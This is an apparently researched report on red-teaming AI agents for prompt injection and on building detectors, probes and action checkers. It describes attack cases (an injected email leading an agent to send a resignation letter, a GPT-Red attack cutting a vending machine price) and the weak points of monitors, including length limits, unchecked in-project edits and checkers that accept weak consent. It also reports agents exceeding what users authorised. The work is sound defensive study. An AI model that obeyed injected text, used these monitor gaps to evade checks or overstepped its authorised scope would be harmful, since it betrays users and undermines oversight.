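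The company can reduce the number of scenarios it needs by testing both versions on the same ones. In the best case, every attack that worked on the old version also works on the new one, and the test only has to detect the additional successes. About 780 scenarios are then enough to distinguish a 1% attack success rate from a 2% rate. If the versions were equally vulnerable, an attack that worked on only one of them would be equally likely to work on either. The chance of six such attacks all working on the same version, whether old or new, would be about 3%. Randomness in the agent's output reduces the advantage of using the same scenarios, so the company will usually need between 780 and 2,300.

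Given these numbers, a pipeline could run a set of 100 scenarios once at every change to reveal a broken defence, and a set of about 2,300 every night to detect a doubling from 1% to 2%.

The small set needs a sensible stopping rule. If the agent's true rate is 1% and the pipeline stops at any success, as in the Promptfoo example, a harmless change will fail 63% of the time. Developers would soon learn to rerun the test until it passed. Stopping at four or more successes works better:

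| True attack success rate | Chance that the pipeline stops the change |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 14% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 99% |

A zero-tolerance rule still makes sense for a short list of known attacks that the agent should always resist, such as the fake message from Grok.

The nightly test also produces false alarms. Even if nothing changes, a test at 5% significance will find a difference on about 18 nights a year, and on about nine of those the agent will appear to have become worse. Repeating the test with new scenarios before withdrawing a release would rule out most of these alarms.

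### What the tests cost

The main cost of a test is

scenarios × repeats × tokens per attempt × price per token.

Suppliers charge for language models by the token, which is a piece of a word. In tests by He and colleagues on four groups of AgentDojo tasks, a small model without defences used averages of 13,000 to 42,000 tokens per task. Most of that is probably text that the model rereads at each turn. The table below is based on an assumed 20,000 tokens per attempt and two illustrative prices, each averaged over the text that the model reads and writes.

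| Test | Attempts | Tokens | At $1 per million | At $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each change | 100 | 2 million | $2 | $20 |
| Each night | 2,300 | 46 million | $46 | $460 |

The nightly test would cost between $17,000 and $168,000 a year. A company that makes 20 changes a day would spend nearly the same amount on the small tests. For an agent that makes payments, even the higher figure may be less than the loss from one successful fraud. The cost would be hard to justify for an agent that only summarises articles, and a weekly run might be enough.

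Speed shouldn't be an obstacle. The small model in the same study averaged between 3.5 and 7.7 seconds per task. At that pace, 100 attempts in a row take about eight minutes and 2,300 take about three hours. A larger model would be slower, but the pipeline can run many copies at once.

The table leaves out the cost of writing new attacks, which can be much higher if the attacker adapts. To test their defences, He and colleagues let an automated attacker revise each attack up to about 250 times. For 40 tasks, this means up to 10,000 attempts and 200 million tokens, or $200 to $2,000 at the prices above, excluding the attacker's own tokens. The company could afford this before a major release but probably not for every change.

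### OpenAI's loop for Atlas

OpenAI has automated the search for new attacks and much of the response to them. Its web browser, Atlas, includes an agent that can click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes.

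Before the attacker submits an injection, it can send a draft to a simulator. The simulator simulates the Atlas agent's response and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can then revise the draft and try again, several times if needed. OpenAI does not disclose this reasoning to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over real ones.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on attacks that had worked, strengthened the safeguards around it, and released it to all Atlas users.

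OpenAI calls this a "rapid response loop", but it did not publish how long it takes to roll out a fix after discovering an attack, how often the loop runs, or how far the attack success rate fell. OpenAI's claim that it finds attacks before criminals do is plausible, given its access to the model and its computing power, but outsiders cannot check it from this account.

Later publications report more results but still don't report how long fixes took. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained at the same time as a varied group of defending models. As the defenders learned to resist its attacks, the attacker had to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding defenders made it search for each one's particular weaknesses.

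OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that, on scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on an older model, GPT-5.1, in 84% of cases, while human testers did so in 13%. This makes GPT-Red a strong source of new test cases. Human testers are still needed because, as Wallace and colleagues point out, they may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

GPT-Red also provided evidence that a simulated copy can be realistic enough for testing. OpenAI had it practise on a simulation of an agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red then attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order.

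The closest published indication of how quickly defenses improve is the interval between models. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That large improvement took several releases, and a fix that arrives with the next model is too late for a user already under attack.

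The figures also depend heavily on which attacks OpenAI chooses for the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. For a harder test, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. On these and other material excluded from training, the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

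By September, OpenAI had retired two of its older sets of injection tests because recent models resisted nearly all the attacks in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to indirect injections in its internal tests rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra. In an external test by Gray Swan with 1,810 selected attacks, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0%. An operator who expects a persistent attacker should plan with the external result because it accounts for repeated attempts.

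### Counting techniques instead of attacks

The number of attacks found in testing, which vendors like to report, can be misleading. He et al. compared two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Each tool trains a language model to write injections. PISmith collected 7,132 working attacks and succeeded on 69% of the tasks, while RL-Hammer collected 4,282 and succeeded on 33%.

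The team then retrained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, using three methods not used in either copy's training. The most effective method against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection succeeded on 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the most effective method against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

The sample of 40 tasks is small; by the formula above, a reliable comparison would have needed about 88 per copy. If the two copies were equally vulnerable, and the tasks gave independent results for each, a gap at least this large would still appear 6 or 7% of the time. In the team's three other combinations of model and training method, PISmith's collection gave a worse result twice, by one task and by two, and a better result once, by one task. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the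 same prompt injection*, adds that the team chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the percentages apply to known weak spots.

The explanation is more convincing than the main figures. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete, it earns more reward by repeating the trick than by looking for another. Both tools try to encourage variety, but the features they use for this respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that their tool could satisfy its variety check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

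To measure how varied the attack techniques were, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent. They reduced the descriptions to a short list of techniques, and a language model rated from 0 to 1 how well that list explained attacks from an outside source. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after an early stage. The team has not checked these ratings against human judgement and does not claim that repetition is the only cause of the weaker defence.

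Their own tool, PIPETTE, gives an extra reward for working attacks that the known techniques do not explain. Its score rose to about 0.6. It also collected the most attacks, 8,299. The copy of Qwen3-4B retrained on them in the same way obeyed on 8 of the 40 tasks. So a large collection is not a disadvantage if it is varied.

Release tests have the same problem, because thousands of rewordings may amount to only a few independent scenarios. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents another attack tool, uses "coverage" to mean the number of distinct ways an attacker can build an injection that works. Developers of leading models judge variety by inspection or use partly unpublished lists of strategies, so coverage can't be compared across methods.

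The invoice company can still label its own stored attacks by technique and calculate a success rate for each technique. Otherwise, an average could hide a serious weakness. Suppose the attacks are divided equally among 50 techniques, and the agent resists every attack that uses the first 49 but none that use the last. The overall attack success rate is 2%, but an adaptive attacker who discovers that last technique will succeed every time.

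### Find, fix and retest

After a test finds a weakness, developers need to know whether their fix worked and what else it changed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety startup, helped Anthropic answer both questions for auto mode, the automated check on actions in Claude Code. In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and noted which ones the check let through. This measured the check's miss rate separately from the agent's own resistance to attacks.

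Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks and recommendations. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about what it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested the check on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The improved check caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

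These figures are roughly consistent. Out of 1,000 attacks, the old check would have missed 120. The fix would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the old check caught, leaving 78 misses, or about 8%. The reported miss rate of 7% is slightly lower, perhaps because it includes the attacks that Anthropic had seen while making the fix.

Apollo would not have found the new misses if it had repeated only the attacks that had succeeded. A stored collection should therefore include attacks the system already resists, even though they seem to waste tokens on most nights.

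Neither Anthropic nor Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) reports how many attacks the exercise used or how the fix affected harmless actions. The second omission matters more, because a check can always lower its miss rate by blocking more actions, harmful or not. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to deliberately difficult attacks, not to real traffic.

Apollo expects to repeat such exercises periodically, when a monitor has a new version or the risk from the models increases. Developers can update a monitor without releasing a new model, so a schedule tied only to model releases would miss some of these updates.

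### New techniques and unannounced changes

A pipeline can only run attacks that a person or a program has already produced. Rehberger's attack on auto mode, for example, was missing from the evaluation that Opus 5 had passed. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Rehberger claims the attack works 80% of the time.

The agent can also change when its operator has changed nothing, because the invoice company rents its model and the supplier may update it without changing its name. OpenAI notes in the Astra system card that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. A customer who relied on the launch figures could therefore be using a model they no longer apply to. If the supplier offers dated versions, the company can stay on one of them and run the full test before it moves to the next. Even then, the supplier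 may change the safeguards it runs around the model.

The nightly test is the main defence against such changes. The documentation of PromptCanary, a small open-source tool, recommends a run at 2 am to "catch silent model changes between deploys". On average, a change will happen 12 hours before the next run. If it raises the attack success rate from 1% to 2%, and each run has an 80% chance of detecting this, the formula for review delays in the previous section gives a mean delay of 18 hours, compared with 45 days for a perfect quarterly review. At 10 malicious items a day, the invoice agent would still read seven or eight of them before the change was detected.

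A nightly run can also miss a change in the agent's tools. Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool worked normally for about an hour before some of its responses began to include instructions for the developer's agent. In a pipeline with simulated tools, the agent would have kept receiving the old, harmless output and passed that night's test.

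## Screening what the system reads

A detector might have caught the instructions from Alibaba Cloud's tool, because it examines the output a tool returns to a live agent before the software adds it to the text the model reads.

### From tool output to decision

Screening usually takes four steps:

1. The software copies the tool output in the form the agent will receive, such as a supplier's email with its sender, date and body.
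2. If the text is too long for the detector, the software cuts it into segments. Prompt Guard 2, a pair of detectors from Meta, takes 512 tokens at a time, or roughly 400 words of English.
3. The detector gives each segment a score between 0 and 1, and the highest score counts for the whole output.
4. If that score is below a threshold, often 0.5, the output goes to the agent. Otherwise the software drops the output, stops the task and asks a person, or passes the output on with a warning.

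Splitting a long document into segments for screening raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless segments, a harmless contract of 20 segments has about a 2% chance of being flagged, assuming the segments are independent. Splitting can also divide an injected instruction so that neither half looks suspicious, which is why some detectors use overlapping segments.

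Other detectors ignore everything beyond a fixed length. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen detectors, each set up according to its documentation, and found that eleven read only the first 512 to 2,048 tokens. An injection on page ten of a contract would get past all eleven unless the operator added a step to split the text into shorter pieces.

The choice at the fourth step matters as much as the score. Dropping an output protects the agent but may remove the invoice it was supposed to pay. A warning keeps the invoice available, but the model has to heed it. Anthropic uses a softer response in Claude for Chrome, its browser agent, where a detected attack triggers an intervention that guides the model's behaviour. (Claude Code's auto mode also has an input screen, in addition to its check on actions.)

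### Classifiers, judges and tracing

Most detectors are small classifiers. Those in Liu's study have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models that run agents. They normally receive only the text to be screened. Their small size and limited input mean they need little compute, but without the user's request they can't always tell whether an instruction is an injection. For example, an email's instruction to "Send the signed contract to Maria" is an injection if the user asked only for a summary of the email, but part of the task if the user asked the agent to do whatever the email requests.

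A judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the user's request along with the tool output. Liu asked two judges whether the output tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested, and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. A judge can in principle tell the two contract cases apart, but it is a much larger model and has to process every output.

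Tracing methods run after the agent proposes an action and identify which text led to it. They can ignore an injection that had no influence. They have the most information of the three but are also the slowest.

### Liu's test of fifteen detectors

Teams often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark. Liu tested whether those scores predict how a detector behaves inside an agent, which required tool outputs that were certain to be harmless. AgentDojo supplies the correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks. Liu ran those calls with no language model and no attack, and obtained 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks.

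To get the injected outputs, Liu placed attacks wherever AgentDojo allows them, reran the same calls, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. An earlier attempt searched for the attack's exact words, but AgentDojo rearranges line breaks when it formats an output, so the search labelled every output containing one common attack as harmless. Detectors that caught those attacks would have appeared to raise false alarms.

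Liu did the same with τ-bench (tau-bench), which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu put the attacks in product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. This produced 1,533 harmless and 584 injected outputs. The third benchmark, BIPIA, inserts attacks into emails, tables and answers to programming questions, and is not built around an agent's tool calls.

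A detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, so Liu compared detectors at the same false-positive rate. Liu set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless outputs in a benchmark, then counted the injected outputs that scored above that threshold. The table gives these detection rates for seven detectors and both judges. The first column of figures instead uses the default threshold and counts a task as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's outputs.

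| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo tasks stopped | Detected, AgentDojo | Detected, τ-bench | Detected, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
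| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard has the best result on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it detects 73.1% of AgentDojo's injections but also flags 20% of its harmless outputs. One harmless output, which contained little more than the message "Password updated.", received the maximum score of 1.00. A threshold high enough to let such text through would also let through nearly all the attacks.

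Four of the fifteen detectors would stop more than half of the harmless AgentDojo tasks at their default settings. An average task has 3.5 outputs, and a false alarm on any one of them stops the task. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs, which stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Tests on ordinary prose would not have revealed this problem. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of clean AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of clean τ-bench outputs.

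The detectors' order was more consistent between the two agent benchmarks for false alarms than for detection. Liu measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Between the agent benchmarks, the correlation was 0.67 for false-positive rates and 0.28 for detection rates. Between BIPIA and AgentDojo, it was 0.01 for detection rates. With only fifteen detectors, the 0.28 could be due to chance, or the true correlation could be moderate. A buyer can learn something about false alarms from someone else's agent benchmark, but it isn't a reliable guide to detection.

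### Why the results depend on training data

Liu found 1,116 BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's published training data, including complete emails and tables with attacks already inserted. In Liu's main test, which used only attacks absent from that data, PIGuard still detected 95.1%, so it had not simply memorised the attacks it was trained on. The rate rose only to 97.9% when the test also included attacks from the training data. PIGuard had learned to recognise attacks inside BIPIA documents, which helped little with attacks inside AgentDojo calendar entries.

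The τ-bench results allow a more direct comparison. Liu took the attacks for that test from a set of 62, 53 of which were also in PIGuard's training data, though only as short prompts. PIGuard detected 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine. Nine attacks are too few to rule out a small benefit from having seen an attack in training, but a large benefit would probably have been visible.

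The Horizon-Labs detector was trained on documents and tool responses with planted instructions. It scored highest on both agent benchmarks, although Liu searched five of its training datasets and found no attacks from any of the benchmarks. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that whether the training data included an attack's wording matters much less.

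The conclusion is plausible, but only these two detectors have enough published information for an audit, and Liu's search could find only exact copies. Sheltron fits the conclusion less well, because its documentation also describes training on agent data, yet it detected 95.2% of injections on τ-bench and only 20.1% on AgentDojo. The two benchmarks format their records differently, so "agent data" may be too broad a category to predict much. Wolf Defender's good result on AgentDojo may partly reflect preparation for that benchmark, since its documentation reports an evaluation on attacks derived from it.

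Formatting alone can change a detector's false-positive rate. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its detection rate barely changed. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of a text, and changing that label from "other" to "tool result" reduced its false-positive rate on τ-bench from 85.6% to 4.4%. Such changes take almost no effort, but they don't make an unsuitable detector usable. Without field names, PIGuard still detected only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

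Detection also depends on the attacker's goal. On BIPIA, attacks that asked for an unrelated, harmless task were the hardest to detect. PIGuard caught 93% of them and Prompt Guard 1 caught 39%, but no other method caught more than 20%. The Qwen judge detected 61% to 69% of attacks involving code but only 1% of those that changed how the model answered the user, as in the pineapple example. Liu asked the judges about actions and tasks and did not try another wording. Both judges are also small models from 2024, so other judges could do better. A company that wants to catch altered answers should ask the judge about them explicitly and then measure the additional false alarms.

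All of Liu's attacks came from public benchmarks and did not change in response to the detector. An adaptive attacker could vary them and keep whichever version scored lowest, so the detection rates in the table are upper bounds. The false-positive rates do not depend on the attacker. Defences that do well against fixed attacks, including detectors, have generally done much worse once attackers adapted to them.

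### The price of deeper analysis

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage tracing method. After the agent proposes an action, a language model processes the user's task, everything the agent has read, and the action. The model's attention weights measure how strongly each piece of text influenced the processing of another. AgentWatcher uses them to select the three passages most closely linked to the action, each about 210 tokens long. A second model then compares these passages with the task, the action and a list of written rules. It gives a short explanation and quotes any injection it finds.

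On AgentDojo, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 71%. Most of the reduction in attacks came from the second stage, since the results were almost identical when Wang and colleagues removed the tracing and gave the second model the full text. Tracing helped more with long inputs. For example, it reduced the success rate of one type of attack on a code-completion dataset from 10% to 3%.

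One screening rule treats content as harmless if it comes from a source the user named. If the task is to read Alice's email, for example, instructions in that email do not count as an injection. This prevents many false alarms, but it would also exempt instructions from an intruder who controls Alice's account.

One AgentWatcher detection took 8.2 seconds on an A100, a data-centre processor. If the invoice company ran AgentWatcher once for each of its 100,000 daily items, it would need about 228 processor-hours a day, or nine to ten processors running around the clock. Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions. If the company ran it only before payments, at 2,000 a day, it would need less than five hours a day on one processor.

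*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments to trace what influences an agent's actions. Each time a tool returns text, the system saves the agent's state and replays the next step without carrying out any real action. The most important replay keeps the user's request but removes instructions from the tool output. If the agent no longer proposes the same action, the action probably depended on those instructions. Other replays replace the user's request with a neutral one, to show what the tool output alone would make the agent do.

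In one test, a user asked an agent to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained an instruction to forward the user's unread email to an attacker. The agent proposed looking up a contact, creating the lunch event, and then reading the unread email. When AgentSentry replayed these steps with a cleaned calendar entry, the agent still proposed the first two actions but not the third. AgentSentry blocked the third action and let the agent continue from the cleaned text, and the agent arranged the lunch without accessing the email.

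Much of AgentSentry's value comes from this ability to continue. On 560 attacked office tasks, the agent with the full system completed the user's task 92.3% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues changed the system to stop at each alarm, still no attack succeeded, but the completion rate fell to 55.4%.

With AgentSentry in place, none of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded on any of the three models tested. AgentSentry wrongly intervened in two to five of 97 harmless tasks (2% to 5%), depending on the model. A small classifier in the same comparison interrupted 61% to 65% of the harmless tasks, similar to the worst of Liu's results. AgentSentry did less well in longer workflows where attacks were delayed or spread over several sources, and 11 of 96 attacks succeeded.

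Zhang and colleagues also wrote attacks to exploit AgentSentry's own design. AgentSentry blocked 17 of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent. The two that succeeded supplied a false recipient as an ordinary piece of data, with no instruction for AgentSentry to remove. A false account number on an otherwise normal invoice would pose the same problem for every detector described here, because the text contains no unusual instructions. To catch it, the company has to compare the number with its own records.

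Replaying steps takes time and tokens even when nothing is wrong. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry raised the mean duration from 17.09 to 37.95 seconds and mean token use from 4,654 to 11,698. At illustrative prices of $1 to $10 per million tokens, that adds between 0.7 and 7 cents per task. A company that processes invoices overnight would hardly notice the delay, but a user waiting for an answer would wait more than twice as long.

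### Reading the model's internal activity

The agent's own model provides information that takes less computation to obtain. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to give a score. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of defences against harmful requests rather than injections, estimates that a probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. The model itself needs roughly 54 billion, so the probe adds almost no computation.

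Researchers usually report a probe's performance as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes for agents introduced in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98.

Those scores are less impressive than they look. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) repeated the standard test on six open models and also ran it on a simple formula that used only seven numbers, such as the count of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. The formula scored 0.91 to 0.98 without using the text itself. In the test data, injections arrived at predictable moments and made outputs longer, so a probe could score well by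 detecting these patterns rather than the injection.

Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with two harmless cases. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A "look-alike" has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. In the applications used for training, the standard probe flagged a median of 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes at its default threshold. Adding such cases to the training data reduced these figures to 17% and 11%.

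The improvement was less clear for detection. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of each unfamiliar application's normal outputs, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the retrained probe caught only 74%. A threshold this strict excludes most clean twins, which hides the standard probe's main fault. A simple classifier based on word frequencies also caught 87%, without access to the model. Kale and Vishwanath did not test adaptive attacks.

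Probe results also vary between models. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five methods that use a model's internal activity and tested them on two open models. PIShield scored 0.94 on a Gemma model and 0.79 on a Qwen model, while another method scored 0.68 and 0.84 respectively. Attention Tracker, which measures how far a model's attention shifts away from the user's request, scored 0.95 and 0.89 on successful attacks but only 0.69 and 0.64 on failed ones. Attention Tracker could suit an operator who wants an alarm only when the agent is about to obey an attack, but it would be a poor way to count attempted attacks.

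These methods require access to the model's hidden states, so only the model's supplier or a company that runs an open model itself can use them. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. The invoice company rents its model, so it depends on its supplier for this kind of screening.

Probes work best as the first part of a cascade, in which a fast detector decides the clear cases and sends the others to a slower one. The design in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds and calls a language model only when the probe's score falls between them. If a probe sent 1% of the invoice company's daily items to a judge that took one second each, the judge would need about 17 minutes a day instead of 28 hours.

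The saving somewhat lowers detection, because both the probe and the judge have to flag an attack. In the applications used for training, the retrained probe caught 95% of successful attacks at a similarly strict threshold. Combined with a judge that detects 57%, as the Qwen judge did on AgentDojo, the pair would catch only about 55% if the two made unrelated mistakes.

### Testing a detector on the company's own outputs

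The invoice company can adapt Liu's method using the closed copy of its agent from the release pipeline. It replays the correct tool calls for many finished invoices and stores each output exactly as the agent would receive it. If the emails are real, someone has to check the high-scoring ones by hand, since a few may contain injections.

The 1% threshold is more reliable when it is set using more harmless outputs. Liu's main AgentDojo test had only 585, so the six highest scores determined the threshold, which is why the 95% interval for the Llama judge's detection rate ran from 27% to 75%. With 10,000 outputs, about 100 would lie above the threshold and the result would be far more stable. Liu also set each threshold on the same outputs used to measure the detector, which favoured every detector. The company should choose the threshold on one half of its harmless outputs, measure the false-positive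 rate on the other half, and then count how many invoices the false alarms would have stopped.

To measure detection, the company inserts attacks into fields that outsiders can write, such as email bodies, file names and payment remarks, and replays the same calls. Any output that differs from its clean version contains an attack. The attacks should include both plain sentences and formatted blocks, and some should appear late in long documents, where a detector with a fixed length limit would miss them. They should also have different goals, from diverting a payment to altering a summary.

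The harmless set needs difficult cases too. Suppliers routinely write instructions to people, such as "please pay within 14 days", and a useful detector has to let these through. The company should also check whether text length alone separates its attacks from its harmless outputs. If it does, the test is too easy, and the company can correct it by inserting harmless text about as long as the attacks into the clean outputs.

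Before trusting a vendor's score, the company should ask whether the detector's training data included the benchmark or anything generated in the same way. It should repeat its own test whenever a tool's output format changes, even if the detector stays the same, because just removing field names cut PIGuard's false-positive rate to a third.

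## Checking actions before they run

An injection that gets past a detector usually does no harm until the agent acts on it. An action check is a rule or model that allows or blocks the agent's request to use a tool before the software carries it out.

### How long a check may take

If the invoice agent sends money to the wrong account by instant transfer, a warning one second later only starts an attempt to get it back. The last useful moment to stop such a payment is just before it runs. Other actions leave more time. Suppose a check takes d seconds, undoing the action takes u seconds, and undoing works only until R seconds after the action starts. The check can run alongside the action if

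d + u < R.

Otherwise the action has to wait for the verdict. R is practically zero for an instant payment, an email to an outsider or the deletion of the only copy of a file. It is long for an edit to a draft, or to a file whose earlier versions the company keeps. A company can also lengthen R. If it sends the day's payments to the bank at 6 pm, staff have four hours to cancel a payment that the agent prepared at 2 pm, so even a slow check can run in parallel.

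Reading a confidential file can't be undone, but it does little harm while the contents stay inside the company. The check can therefore run in parallel with the read, provided that any later attempt to send data out has to wait until it has been checked.

Checking an action before it runs delays it. A three-second check on each of 2,000 daily payments delays each payment by three seconds, which no supplier will notice. The same check before each of 40 steps in a coding task adds two minutes while a developer waits, so designers try to make as few actions wait as they can.

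### Auto mode's tiers and stages

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions in roughly this way. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Its design dates from March 2026, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described three tiers:

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run without a check. So do actions that the user has explicitly allowed, unless the permission is so broad that it would let the agent run any code.
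2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because developers can review and reverse them through version control.
3. Everything else waits for a checker, which is a separate language model. This includes shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

A screen works alongside the tiers, adding a warning to any tool output that looks like an injection before the agent receives it. To succeed, an attack has to get past the screen or overcome its warning, get the agent to follow it, and lead to an action that the checker classifies as safe and in line with the user's request.

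The checker works in two stages. In the fast first stage, it answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it examines the same material in a slower second stage, reasoning step by step before deciding. The two stages' inputs differ only in the final instruction, so the system can reuse nearly all the processing from the first stage.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
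|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data thefts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent oversteps while trying to help, for example by using a password it happened to find. The second stage withdraws about 95% of the false alarms, but also about 11% of the correct alarms on overeager actions and 4% of those on data thefts. This tradeoff suits most coding work, but not work where a single miss could be ruinous.

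The 17% is also imprecise, since it corresponds to about nine of the 52 actions and has a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. None of the three sets consists of real prompt injections. Anthropic tuned the checker mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, reasoning that a dangerous action should be blocked whatever caused it.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the action as dangerous but accepted weak evidence of consent. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not consented to overwriting the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the checker's instructions to correct this, but every version made the checker worse overall.

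### Why a block does not end the task

When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. The agent can then continue, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. In a session with 200 checked actions, a false-positive rate of 0.4% gives a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, if errors are independent. If each block ended the session, long tasks would often fail unnecessarily.

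A hijacked agent can retry too. At a miss rate of 5.7%, the chance that at least one data theft gets through is 16% in three independent attempts and 69% in 20. Real attempts would resemble each other, so these figures are probably too high, but they show why the number of retries needs a limit. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the process.

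### What the checker does not receive

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the checker that a dangerous action is safe. It also removes tool outputs because an attacker's text enters through them. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a website, the checker can recognise, without reading the file, that the user never asked for this. The file therefore cannot influence the checker directly.

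The drawback is that the checker often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel job 4812 and the user never mentioned that number, the checker can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it guessed.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 deliberately vague requests, such as cancelling old jobs or deleting outdated files. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Some never reached the checker because edits inside the project folder run unchecked, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. Of the unauthorised actions it did evaluate, the checker missed 70%. Ji, Li and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from ordinary work.

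Much of this failure may come from requests that don't state what is off limits. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. However, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output. For example, one user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say that colleagues' files were off limits.

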